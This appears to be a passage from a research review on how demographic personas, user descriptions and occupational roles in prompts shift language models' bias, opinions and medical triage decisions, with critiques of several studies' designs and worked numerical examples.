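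Li, Shirado and Das conclude that bias in decisions has grown as models have advanced. In their results, almost all the growth came between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5-turbo, and the average score has stayed near 0.5 since. They note that most GPT-3 agents chose the same action whatever their description. GPT-3 may therefore have scored low because it made little use of the persona, not because it was fairer.

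The written personas also account for much of the effect. In the first step, the researchers asked the model how likely the person would be to evacuate, which meant the model could write a stereotype into the persona and then follow it. When they gave GPT-4o only a name and an attribute, or a persona written without the scenario, gender and race no longer made a significant difference in the flood scenario. Differences between political groups depended less on the written persona.

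The effect of a bare "You are a woman" may therefore be much smaller than these headline figures. The risk is greater when a program expands a short role into a detailed character for a known task, as optimisers that write whole prompts can do. The added detail may contain assumptions nobody asked for.

### Describing the user instead of the model

In *Position is Power*, Neumann and colleagues gave the model descriptions of the user but no demographic identity of its own. They compared putting the description in the system prompt, as if a developer or a memory feature had supplied it, with having the user state it in a message.

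The experiments used a smaller and a larger model from each of three companies: GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Pro. The 50 descriptions covered race, political opinion, religion, trade union membership, health, and sex or sexual orientation. Most of these categories come from European data protection law, which treats them as especially sensitive.

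In one task, the model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each of the 50 kinds of user. A classifier then scored how negative every text was. If s_ij is the score of the text about group j written for user i, the bias for group j is

B_j = max_i s_ij − min_i s_ij

If a text about centrists scores 0.7 when the user is a nationalist and 0.1 when the user is a centrist, and the scores for all other users fall in between, B is 0.6. Neumann and colleagues averaged B over the 50 groups for each placement and subtracted the user-message average from the system-prompt average.

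| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google | 0.062 | 0.197 |

Descriptions in the system prompt led to more variation than descriptions in a user message on every model except GPT-4o-mini, which showed almost no difference. The effect was larger for the bigger model from each company. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists help maintain economic inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, and that they lack courage when it identified the user as a nationalist. When users gave the same identities in a message, the model described centrists neutrally to both.

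In the other task, which tested decisions, each model ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants, disaster relief and legal aid. The researchers compared each ranking with the one produced without a user description, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders. Explicit descriptions changed the rankings more when they were in the system prompt than in the user message for every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku.

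In one transplant example, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, B, C, D when the user said they were Black, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt contained that description instead. Only one of the six pairs of patients changed order, so τ between the two rankings is about 0.67. With the description in the system prompt, the model also imitated Black American speech in its explanation.

Neumann and colleagues call these changes in ranking allocative bias. The changes show that an irrelevant fact about the user can affect who gets priority. The study compared rankings for different users but did not test whether patients from one group consistently ranked lower, so it does not show that any demographic group receives less.

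The design also does not isolate the effect of position, because the wording differed between the two placements. The user message contained only "I am" followed by the identity. The system prompt contained "You are talking to" followed by the identity, plus an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction alone could explain why the model adopted a socialist's or a nationalist's view of centrists. A clean test would put identical sentences in both places. The results still show how a tailoring instruction can affect a model's answers, and developers do write such instructions.

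Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku also sometimes confused the user's identity with their own, beginning their responses as though they had the user's chronic illness. Describing only the user in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the model won't adopt the user's identity.

Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, tested newer models on a more technical task. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B 1,055 programming problems, with and without a description of the developer the model was helping. The 18 descriptions combined three nationalities, three genders and two levels of experience. On Gemini, a description lowered the share of correct programs by 1.5 percentage points on average. On GPT-OSS, every description raised accuracy, by 3.4% to 5.7%.

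All 18 descriptions raised accuracy on GPT-OSS, so much of the effect there probably comes from having any description, and less from the group it names. Replies also often contained greetings in the developer's supposed language or remarks about their nationality. The researchers had tried five wordings and chosen the one that produced the most such remarks, so other wordings would probably produce fewer.

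In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's identity, including names and explicit statements, across seven models. The results were highly correlated overall, but the choice of cue could change the conclusion about bias. They advise against relying on a single cue, especially one that real users would rarely give.

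### Prompts that nobody sees in full

A system prompt can contain text from the model's provider, the company that builds on the model, and another company that adapts the product for its customers. Neumann and colleagues point out that each usually sees only its own text. Asking the model for the rest may not help, because a system prompt that Microsoft suggests to its customers instructs the model to keep its rules confidential.

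Two parts of a prompt that look harmless can cause bias together. Suppose a memory feature adds "The user is a 58-year-old woman" to a prompt in which a careers service has written "Adapt your advice to the user's background". The model now has a demographic fact and a reason to use it, so it might steer older women away from ambitious jobs even though nobody instructed it to.

An invented example shows why separate tests can miss this. Let G be the gap between the average scores a model gives to men's and women's applications. Suppose G is 1 point with neither layer, 1 point with only layer A, 2 points with only layer B, and 6 points with both. The author of A finds no effect, and the author of B finds one extra point. The part of the gap that comes from the combination is

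6 − 1 − 2 + 1 = 4 points

With two layers, only someone who can test all four versions can find the bias. With k layers there are 2^k versions, so four layers require testing 16. If the bias appears only in the finished product, no company can tell from its own text which layer caused it.

An optimiser also scores a company's prompt only alongside the other layers present during the search. If those layers contain no facts about users, even a fitness score that penalised demographic bias could not measure the effect of a memory feature supplying them later. The company would have to include realistic user descriptions in the test, and repeat it when another party changes its layer.

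### Whether faithful acting requires group differences

One could object that some of these differences are just accurate role-play, and that a persona that made no difference would be a failure. A model playing a child should not solve university physics problems, and one playing a conservative should not vote like a liberal. Gupta and colleagues told the model to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities.

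This objection holds when the purpose is to portray people and the attribute is connected with the behaviour. Luz de Araujo and colleagues allow for this by expecting a persona's education level to affect its score. Li, Shirado and Das give the example of a government that uses simulated residents to plan for a flood. Studies have found that women evacuate more often than men, so a simulation without that difference could lead to a worse plan.

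An instruction to be faithful to the persona does not justify the physically disabled persona's lower score, because a physical disability does not stop anyone from answering a history question. An accurate portrayal would have scored the same as the able-bodied persona. The model instead acted out a false belief about disabled people.

A real group difference also justifies only a simulated difference of similar size. If 55% of one group and 45% of another would evacuate, a faithful simulation with 100 agents per group would have about 55 and 45 evacuations, a DPD of 0.10. If the model instead gives every agent the most common choice in its group, the simulation has 100 and 0 evacuations, a DPD of 1. The direction of the difference is still right, but all the variation within each group is gone. The near-unanimous Asian and Black agents in the protest scenario look much more like this second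 simulation than like real populations.

Li, Shirado and Das checked the direction of GPT-4o's differences against published studies of people. They found six predictions supported by several studies, and GPT-4o's agents matched all six. GPT-4o's differences were significant in every case except gender and the choice between astronaut and plumber, so that match may be chance. The researchers describe the models' differences as amplified versions of real ones, but acknowledge that they could compare only directions, not sizes.

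The results give another reason to doubt that GPT-4o played the roles faithfully. About 73% of the agents defined by gender evacuated, compared with 39% of those defined by politics. Everyone with a gender also has some political position, and nearly all the conservative agents stayed at home, so both results could describe the same population only if it had hardly any conservatives. Whichever attribute the prompt mentioned seems to have dominated the decision.

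A persona can also fail to match the answers that members of its group actually gave. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* compared models' labels with those of people from particular demographic groups. Giving a model the matching persona changed its performance very little overall, but tended to worsen it for older African Americans, especially with Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B.

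The objection is weakest when the prompt describes the user, because the model then has no character to play. It may have good reasons to adapt its language or examples to the user, but the user's race is no reason to move one transplant patient ahead of another.

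## Occupational roles and prejudice about social groups

The instruction "You are an architect" names no social group, unlike a demographic persona, but it may still affect what a model writes about social groups. *Fairness Testing of Large Language Models in Role-Playing* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes BiasLens, a large automated test for such effects. This team is different from the one that studied bias inheritance. The results below come from the version of the paper published in July 2026, which covers ten models.

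### How BiasLens identifies biased answers

BiasLens uses GPT-4o to write both the roles and the questions.

1. GPT-4o lists 50 roles for each of 11 attributes, 550 in all. One attribute is occupation, with roles such as police officer, lawyer and architect. The others include race, religion, age, gender and culture.
2. GPT-4o writes 60 questions for each role: 20 yes/no questions, 20 multiple-choice questions and 20 "why" questions.
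3. Each of the ten models answers every question three times. The role is part of the question, for example "Suppose you are an architect", and not a separate system prompt.
4. Fixed rules or judging models decide whether the answers are biased.

GPT-4o had to write the yes/no questions so that "No" is the unbiased answer. A model's answer counts as biased if the model replies "Yes" at least twice in three tries. In the multiple-choice questions, the last option is to decline to choose between the groups, and the answer counts as biased if the model picks something else at least twice.

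The "why" questions assume a stereotype is true. One tells the model to suppose it is a police officer and asks why it believes that people with tattoos are often in gangs. Three copies of GPT-4o-mini judge each of the three replies. A reply counts as biased if at least two judges call it unfair, and the overall answer counts as biased if at least two replies are.

With 33,000 questions and ten models, there were 330,000 combinations of question and model. BiasLens found 107,580 biased answers, or about 33%. (Li and colleagues dropped 136 questions that contained placeholders such as "Group A", which hardly affects the percentage.)

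### The architect example

One multiple-choice question asked whether Asian or European architects produce more functional designs. With no role, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B both selected the option not to choose. When the question began with an instruction to suppose they were an architect, GPT-4o-mini chose the Asian architects and Llama-3-70B chose the Europeans. Each model gave the same answer all three times.

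The role clearly changed the answers, but the two models favoured opposite groups, so it did not bring out one shared prejudice. A simpler explanation is that the role made both models more likely to express an opinion. Architects have views about buildings, so answering "I cannot make any choice" may be out of character for a model playing one.

The example doesn't establish that either model preferred a group. GPT-4o-mini picked option A and Llama-3-70B picked option B, but language models sometimes favour an option because of its position. Swapping the groups and asking again would separate the two explanations. If GPT-4o-mini still picked option A, it would now be choosing the Europeans. BiasLens counts choosing either group as biased, so the multiple-choice results measure how often models choose between groups, not which groups they disfavour.

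### Results for occupations

The 50 occupational roles led to 9,711 biased answers out of about 30,000, or 32%, which is close to the overall rate. Occupation ranked fifth of the 11 attributes. Cultural and racial roles had the highest rates, at about 42% each, and gender roles had the lowest, at 27%.

| Model | Biased answers, occupational roles | Biased answers, all roles | Same questions, no role | Fall without a role |
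|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1,571 | 16,963 | 12,920 | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-v2.5 | 1,306 | 14,566 | 11,421 | 21.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,170 | 12,644 | 9,868 | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1,072 | 12,007 | 7,655 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1,064 | 11,189 | 7,470 | 33.2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 770 | 8,782 | 7,508 | 14.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | 752 | 7,579 | 5,602 | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 704 | 8,015 | 6,754 | 15.7% |
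| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 658 | 8,081 | 6,705 | 17.0% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 644 | 7,754 | 5,594 | 27.9% |

Each model answered about 3,000 questions in an occupational role. The share of biased answers ranged from 21% for Qwen1.5-110B to 52% for Llama-3-8B. It varied even more by type of question, from 7% for yes/no questions to 40% for multiple-choice questions and 50% for "why" questions.

The figure for "why" questions is probably too high. People who checked a sample of the replies agreed with the judging models on 80.7% of them. The judges missed few biased replies (2.6%), so most of the disagreements must have been over replies that the judges called biased and people considered fair. If the sample is typical, about a third of the "why" replies marked as biased were false alarms.

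The paper also states that the judging model was not among the models tested, but GPT-4o-mini was both the judge and a tested model. It doesn't seem to have judged its own answers leniently, since it had the second-highest number of biased "why" answers.

### Why the counts are not rates in ordinary use

The 33% figure comes from a test designed to find bias. The instructions given to GPT-4o for the occupational roles asked for groups that "may have a higher likelihood of discriminating against others", and GPT-4o then wrote questions meant to draw out each role's prejudices. Users rarely ask questions like these, such as asking a model in the role of an architect to rank colleagues by continent.

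This design is reasonable for finding faults, but it doesn't show how often users would meet a biased answer. Even the ranking of models may not carry over to ordinary use. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared contrived tests of gender and occupation with more realistic tasks. The contrived tests included working out whether "she" referred to a physician or a secretary. In the realistic tasks, seven models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of typical users, and exercises for people learning English. The contrived tests were no better than chance at identifying the model that was least biased in the realistic tasks. Results were also largely inconsistent from one realistic task to another.

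### What changed when the role was removed

The stronger evidence in BiasLens comes from asking the same questions without the role statement. All ten models gave significantly fewer biased answers, 23.8% fewer on average. The total number of biased answers fell from 107,580 to 81,497, or from about 33% of answers to 25%. Both conditions included the same provocative questions, so those questions can't explain the difference by themselves.

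Without any role, the models still gave about three quarters as many biased answers as they did with one. Roles therefore added to the bias that BiasLens detected, but most of it seems to come from the questions and the models.

The effect also depended on the type of question. Removing the role reduced biased answers by 27% for "why" questions and 23% for multiple-choice questions, but by only 6% for yes/no questions. On yes/no questions, four of the ten models became more biased without a role, and DeepSeek-v2.5's biased answers rose from 209 to 412.

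The comparison lacks a neutral role such as "Suppose you are a person", as does the card-game experiment with demographic personas, so some of the increase may come from role-play in general. If a neutral role produced just as many biased answers, the occupation would hardly matter.

The published results without a role are not split by attribute, so they give no separate figure for occupations. If occupational roles followed the overall pattern, removing them would eliminate about 2,350 of their 9,711 biased answers. But the other ten attributes account for nearly 98,000 biased answers, so they could explain the whole fall of 26,083 even if occupational roles had no effect.

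### What this implies for "You are a professor"

BiasLens shows that adding a role can make a model more likely to generalise about social groups. Developers therefore have reason to test the professor role rather than assume that the model will remain as cautious as the default assistant.

BiasLens does not show that "You are a professor" has this effect, and the average effect may differ in size for that role. GPT-4o selected the roles as likely to discriminate, and most of them name a demographic group, a culture or some other trait instead of a job.

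Even if the effect were the same size, its importance would depend on what users ask. Suppose one message in 1,000 invites the model to compare social groups, and the role raises the share of biased answers to such messages by 8 percentage points. The role would add 8 biased answers per 100,000 messages. The number could be far higher in a chatbot that discusses politics or immigration. The calculation also leaves out tasks that BiasLens did not test, such as marking essays, where a model can treat people unequally without being asked about groups.

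Some evidence suggests that assigning a model an ordinary occupation affects its opinions. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) assigned five open models 234 occupations, including accountant, teacher and nurse. In each role, the models answered ten questions from international surveys of values, on subjects such as religion, trust and national pride. The researchers then plotted the answers on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression.

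Nearly all the roles stayed in a Western-leaning part of the map but moved within it. Accounting, insurance and cybersecurity roles produced more secular answers, while design, counselling and education roles leaned towards self-expression. Two mathematical occupations also differed, with actuaries on the secular side and theoretical computer scientists further towards self-expression. A label such as "mathematician" may therefore introduce values that the label for another job requiring similar skills would not.

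These shifts are closer to professional bias than to prejudice. Eren and colleagues did not test how the models treated anyone, and they had no survey of real accountants or actuaries to show whether the answers were typical of the job.

A role can also reduce prejudice, though not in every model. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) tested whether role prompting makes models respond more equally to African American English and Standard American English. A judging model scored the responses for bias from 1 to 10. With role prompting, the gap between the dialects' scores fell from 2.03 to 0.67 points for Claude Haiku, but rose from 1.19 to 1.47 for Llama 3.2. Asked about jobs, Llama 3.2 still matched speakers of African American English with work such as construction and warehousing, and speakers of Standard American English with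 teaching, counselling and journalism.

### The people that models invent for an occupation

An occupation could carry prejudice through the kind of person a model associates with it. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied these associations by asking four models to invent people in 41 occupations. The prompt was "Generate a profile for:", followed by the occupation and "in the United States". Each profile had a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and short biography. The prompt did not ask for a balanced mix, and every request started a new conversation, so a model could not balance its choices across profiles.

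GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium each produced 10,000 profiles per occupation, and DeepSeek V3.1 produced 1,000. That comes to about 1.27 million, although the paper gives a total of more than 1.5 million. The researchers compared the profiles with 2023 US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures on the shares of women and of four racial or ethnic groups in each occupation.

The clearest result is that the models produced too little variety. In the typical occupation, the most common gender made up 100% of the profiles from DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% of those from GPT-4, and 89% of those from Gemini.

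The dominant gender usually matched that of the real workforce. It was the opposite in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, and in 20 of those 27, women were the majority in an occupation that is mostly male in reality.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Women in generated profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 15% | 78% (Gemini) |
| Software developer | 20% | 85% (Gemini) |
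| Chef | 23% | 59% to 100% (all four models) |
| Chemist | 36% | more than half (three of four models) |
| Doctor | 46% | more than half (three of four models) |

The paper reports no results for professors or mathematicians. The closest occupations it covers are engineers, chemists and software developers, and the results for these suggest that we should not assume a model will represent a mathematician as a man.

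Race was also heavily skewed. Averaged over models and occupations, White workers were underrepresented by 31 percentage points relative to official figures and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12. Some occupations had almost no variety. Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic, and Mistral overrepresented Asian biologists by 87 points.

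Different labelling could explain about 11 of the 31 points missing from the models' figure for White workers, but not the rest. The official statistics count a worker who is both Hispanic and White in both groups, while the models gave fewer than 1% of people more than one label. A model that describes such a worker only as Hispanic will therefore appear to have left out a White worker. If both sources counted people in the same way, the four average differences would add up to about zero, but they add up to −11 points.

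The direction of the gender skew is also uncertain, so the lack of variety is a firmer finding than any overall tilt towards men or women. By plain averages, women were slightly overrepresented. In a pooled regression that gives less weight to unusual occupations, women were underrepresented by an estimated 6 points in an occupation with a typical share of women. In separate regressions for each model, GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek overrepresented women and only Gemini underrepresented them, even though Gemini reversed male majorities most often.

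### How training changes the picture

A model learns associations with occupations from ordinary text, but later training can change them. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested one model, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, at four stages of its training, each of which its developers have released. The model wrote short life stories about people in 15 occupations, and a classifier inferred each person's gender when the prompt had not specified it.

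The odds that the person was a woman rose with each stage of training. They were 2.31 times the odds for the original model, a text predictor, after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferred answers, and 3.14 times after training on tasks with checkable solutions. If the original model made half the people in an occupation women, odds 3.14 times as high would mean about 76% women.

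The final model overrepresented women relative to the US workforce, except in the most male-dominated jobs. Later training raised the share of women but largely preserved the differences between occupations, so stereotypes about which jobs are more female remained.

The example answers do not explain the change. They contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and for most of the 15 occupations they mentioned men more often than women. A developer therefore can't use word counts from a model's training data to predict how it will portray an occupation, and updating the model may change that portrayal.

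### Why a skewed picture does not prove unequal treatment

Even if 95% of the engineers a model invents are women, the instruction "You are an engineer" won't necessarily make it favour women's job applications, or men's. A hypothetical example with two models shows why.

| | Women among invented engineers | Men's lead in CV scores, no role | Men's lead in CV scores, engineer role |
|---|---|---|---|
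| Model A | 95% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Model B | 50% | 1 point | 4 points |

The engineers that Model A invents are very skewed demographically, but giving it the engineer role adds no bias to its scores. Model B invents a perfectly balanced group of engineers, yet the role adds 3 points of bias. A developer who only counted the invented engineers would worry about Model A, even though the role adds bias only to Model B.

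A model that invents an engineer has to supply a gender because the prompt leaves it out, whereas a model that scores a CV already has the applicant's name and doesn't need to guess. A role instruction also describes the model, not the applicant, so even if the model imagined itself as a female engineer, that would not determine whether it favoured women, favoured men or treated them alike.

The 41-occupation study gives an example of this separation. In the official figures, the median pay gap across the occupations compared was about $7,600 a year in men's favour, but in the profiles from three of the four models it was zero. These models distributed jobs very unevenly across social groups, but usually gave men and women in the same job the same salary. An invented salary is only a weak test of treatment, since nobody's pay depends on it.

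Gadhia and colleagues also found a difference in the other direction when they had OLMo 3 write stories about people whose gender the prompt did state. Later training made the stories about men clearly more varied in content, but the increase for women was small after the first stage and not significant after the next two. The training that made women more common in the stories therefore added less variety when the prompt specified a woman than when it specified a man.

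A model's associations can still influence its decisions. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared occupational gender stereotypes in Llama 3 8B before and after adding step-by-step prompts, and found a correlation of at least 0.97 between the two. The prompts reduced the overall bias but did not change its direction. This is good evidence that a prompt does not erase a model's associations, although the comparison covers stereotypes about who does which job, not how the model treats applicants.

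Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, came closer to showing a causal link. As the FairGap researchers did for gender, they derived a direction for expertise in a model's activations, using sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" and sentences claiming long experience. When they changed only the user's stated race, gender or income, the model's activations sometimes shifted along this direction, although the difficulty of its written answers hardly varied with race or gender. The paper is inconsistent about how strong the race and gender effects were, since its text describes differences but the caption of its main chart lists none as significant.

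They then shifted the models' activations along this direction while the models decided whether to hire candidates for an IT job. Gemma-2-2B recommended 50% of the candidates without this intervention, 75% when the researchers pushed its activations towards expertise, and 25% when they pushed them the other way. An internal association with competence can therefore change hiring decisions. But the researchers chose the size of the push, and the experiment does not show that a candidate's name or a role instruction moves the activations far enough to have the same effect.

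In some tasks, the problem is how the model portrays an occupation. If a publisher uses a model to write exam questions and every housekeeper in them is Hispanic, the questions reinforce a stereotype even if the model would mark all students by the same standard. The 41-occupation study is a good reason to check for this, but its prompts named an occupation for the person being described, not for the model. Only an ablation would show whether "You are a professor" makes the exam questions more stereotyped.

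## Physician and nurse roles in medical triage

Medical triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, is a good place to look for professional bias. An emergency doctor sees many strokes and learns to fear missing one, while a family doctor sees many headaches that pass without treatment, so the two might judge the same patient differently. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a one-sentence role shifts a language model's triage decisions in a similar way.

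The sentence "You are a {persona}" assigned the role. The roles were emergency department nurse, emergency department physician, and bold and cautious versions of the physician. The two controls were a "helpful assistant" and no persona. Nothing else in the prompts changed, so comparing a role with no persona isolates the effect of the persona sentence.

The researchers tested each of five open medical models on three tasks. The models were MedGemma-27B and four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, with 7, 8, 70 and 72 billion parameters.

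- **Emergency triage.** The model read the records of 1,466 patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke and chose between staying at home, routine care and emergency care.
- **Primary-care triage.** It made the same choice for 201 routine cases.
- **Patient safety.** It answered 466 open-ended questions designed to draw out harmful advice, overconfident diagnosis, unlicensed medical practice, misinformation or stigma.

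### Better in emergencies, worse in routine care

The emergency roles had opposite effects in the two triage tasks.

| Measure | Emergency triage | Primary-care triage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | up by as much as 20 points | down by about 10 points |
| Calibration error | down by about 20 points | up |
| Match between stated answer and most probable option | up 4 points on HuatuoGPT-72B, mixed elsewhere | down by about 20 points on some smaller models |

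Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 80% confident in its answers and gets 60% of them right has an error of 20 points. The paper's abstract describes the primary-care losses as comparable to the emergency gains, but in the detailed results the accuracy loss is about half the largest gain.

The roles also made the models send more patients to emergency care. The largest increase was 21 percentage points, on HuatuoGPT-7B. Abdullahi and colleagues also found that the ratio of patients rated too urgent to those rated not urgent enough rose by up to 0.76, on HuatuoGPT-70B. The higher ratio could come from more unnecessary referrals, fewer missed emergencies or both.

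The words "bold" and "cautious" had no consistent effect. The cautious physician sent more patients to emergency care than the bold one on HuatuoGPT-72B (72% versus 69%) and HuatuoGPT-7B, but fewer on MedGemma (85% versus 87%) and HuatuoGPT-8B. One possible reason is that "cautious" is ambiguous in triage. It could mean sending patients to hospital when in doubt, or not alarming them without good evidence.

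The experiment leaves some doubt about what caused the main effect. Both occupations included the words "Emergency Department", and one of the permitted answers was that the patient should seek emergency care, so the word "emergency" may have mattered more than the job. Abdullahi and colleagues did not test "You are a physician" or "You are a family doctor", which would help to separate the two explanations.

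### What model judges and clinicians preferred

Three language models, GPT-5 and the two largest HuatuoGPT models, also ranked the answers written under different roles. Their rankings agreed poorly on individual cases (Cohen's κ between 0 and 0.1, where 0 is chance agreement), but averaged over many cases, they ranked the medical roles above the controls for safety, helpfulness and factual accuracy. They also ranked the medical roles' reasoning higher in emergency triage, but this advantage shrank or disappeared in primary care.

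Some results ran opposite to the averages. On questions about unlicensed medical practice, the judges rated HuatuoGPT-70B as safer and more helpful with no persona than with a physician persona. Telling a model it is a physician could plausibly make it less cautious about acting as one.

Three clinicians then compared pairs of answers without knowing which role had produced them. When they were at least 50% confident, they preferred the medical role in 77.5% of comparisons on safety and 59.2% on triage reasoning. Their agreement on safety was moderate (κ = 0.43), though this figure comes from only 16 responses. They had little confidence in most of their judgements about reasoning.

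Abdullahi and colleagues take these preferences as support for the model judges on safety, but given how they chose the cases, the preferences are also partly evidence against the judges. They used 25 safety cases in which all three judges had preferred a medical role and 25 in which all three had preferred a control. Clinicians who always agreed with the judges would therefore have chosen the medical role half the time. If the clinicians' confident answers were evenly divided between the two sets, the 77.5% figure means that they favoured medical roles more than the judges did and disagreed with the judges in at least 27.5% of comparisons.

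Neither group's preferences show which triage decisions were correct. The model judges were instructed not to use or infer the right answer, and a well-argued explanation can still support sending a patient to the wrong place.

### One ranking, two thresholds

A triage decision combines an estimate of how likely the patient is to need emergency care with a threshold for acting on it. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, use standard decision theory to relate the threshold to the costs of the two possible mistakes. With p for the probability of an emergency, sending the patient to hospital is the better choice when

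p × (cost of a missed emergency) > (1 − p) × (cost of an unnecessary referral)

This is the same as requiring p to exceed the threshold

t = cost of an unnecessary referral / (cost of an unnecessary referral + cost of a missed emergency)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, t is 1/2. If missing an emergency is ten times worse, t is 1/11, so a patient with a 10% chance of an emergency should go to hospital.

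Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability of an emergency and the triage decision in separate conversations. All the models ranked patients well, giving a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency at least 95% of the time, but their default thresholds for treating a case as an emergency differed widely. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, had caught only 48% of emergencies in an earlier test. The researchers attribute much of this low rate to a high threshold, though the service missed more emergencies than a high threshold alone would explain.

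They showed that a sentence in a prompt can move the threshold for referral, though they did not test roles. When the prompt stated how much worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary referral, capable models generally changed their decisions in the requested direction.

An invented example shows how an emergency role could help in one setting and hurt in another by doing the same thing. Suppose a model gives 20 patients these scores for urgency, from 0 to 100:

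- ten emergencies: 95, 90, 85, 80, 75, 70, 55, 45, 40, 15
- ten mild cases: 65, 40, 30, 20, 20, 15, 15, 10, 10, 10

Without a role, the model sends everyone who scores above 50 to hospital. With the emergency physician role, it sends everyone above 25.

| Threshold | Emergencies sent to hospital | Mild cases sent to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 25 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

With the role, the model catches two more of every ten emergencies but also sends two more of every ten mild cases to hospital, so it is no better at distinguishing them. Its accuracy rises from 72% to 88% in a hospital where 90% of patients are emergencies, and falls from 88% to 72% in a clinic where 10% are.

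This explanation fits the results of *The Persona Paradox*, including the changes in calibration. Raising the estimated probability of an emergency for every patient leads to the same decisions as lowering the threshold. It would also make a model's confidence more accurate where most patients have emergencies and less accurate where few do. But Abdullahi and colleagues did not test whether the models still ranked patients in the same order, so part of the improvement on emergency cases may come from better recognition of strokes.

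Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) offer more direct evidence in *Consistent but Biased* that a persona can move a decision threshold. They simulated a spine surgery department with seven AI agents and 20 published cases. Only the instructions to the head of department and the deputy changed between runs, while the case reports and risk assessments stayed the same. The head chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs with no persona, 93% with an autocratic persona and 2% with an avoidant one. Surgery was still the eventual plan in at least 88% of runs under every persona, so the personas mainly changed how readily the head operated without further tests.

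The order of the cases was largely the same with the autocratic head as with the head with no persona, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the rates for individual cases. The autocratic head hesitated over only three cases, and the head with no persona had never operated immediately in any of them.

These personas described temperaments instead of occupations, and the autocratic head's rules included deciding quickly, so some of the effect comes from the model following instructions. Personality descriptions without rules of conduct still produced 57% of the autocratic effect and 76% of the avoidant one.

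### What an optimiser would do with the role

A prompt optimiser that rewards average accuracy would keep or drop the emergency role according to the mix of cases in its benchmarks. Suppose the role adds 20 points in emergency triage and costs 10 in primary care, and w is the weight of emergency triage in the fitness score. The score then changes by

20w − 10(1 − w) = 30w − 10 points

The role raises the score whenever emergency triage has more than a third of the weight. If every patient in *The Persona Paradox* counted equally, emergency triage would have 88% of the weight and the role would raise the score by about 16 points. If the two tasks counted equally, the role would raise it by 5 points. If primary care had 80% of the weight, the role would lower the score by 4 points, and the search would probably discard the role.

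The search would work correctly each time, but the prompt it selected would suit only places with a similar mix of patients. A developer who optimised a prompt on emergency records and then used it in a family doctor's clinic would introduce a professional bias that had raised the prompt's fitness score during optimisation.

Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally. In the clinic from the earlier example, 100 patients would include 10 emergencies and 90 mild cases. Lowering the threshold reduces missed emergencies from 3 to 1 and raises unnecessary referrals from 9 to 27. If a missed emergency is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary referral, the total harm falls slightly, from 39 to 37, although accuracy drops by 16 points. If it is five times as harmful, the total rises from 24 to 32. Whether the shift is a harmful bias therefore depends on how much weight each mistake should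 get, and optimising for accuracy gives them the same weight.

Rewarding consistency would not solve the problem. In the surgery simulation, all three runs of the same case agreed 50% of the time with no persona, 85% with the autocratic head and 90% with the avoidant one. A fitness score based on agreement would therefore favour both personas over no persona, even though the two make opposite decisions. Bai and colleagues point out that the higher agreement is close to what chance would produce when one decision is so common.

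A developer who wants a lower threshold could state it directly, for example by writing that a missed emergency is ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral. Anyone who reads the prompt can then question that choice, which would be hidden in a role instruction such as "You are an emergency department physician". The developer would still have to check the result, because Yamin and colleagues found that some models followed such instructions only weakly.

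### Cancer specialists, lawyers and a librarian

Medical roles do not always change decisions. *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure* (Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a surgical, medical and radiation oncologist on 100 cases of gastrointestinal cancer. Its recommendations matched a real hospital panel's in 84, 84 and 78 cases respectively, and the differences were not significant. All three roles agreed with one another in 72 cases. The roles clearly changed the vocabulary, but GPT-5 in the surgical role still recommended treatments from other specialties in 61% of its answers.

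This is good evidence against a large effect on GPT-5, but it does not rule out a smaller one, because most of the study's comparisons had little statistical power. Two roles could also agree with the panel equally often but make opposite errors. For example, each could get 16 cases wrong, one by recommending too much surgery and the other too much chemotherapy. The difference from the triage results may also be due to the models, because GPT-5 is a stronger general model than the five medical ones.

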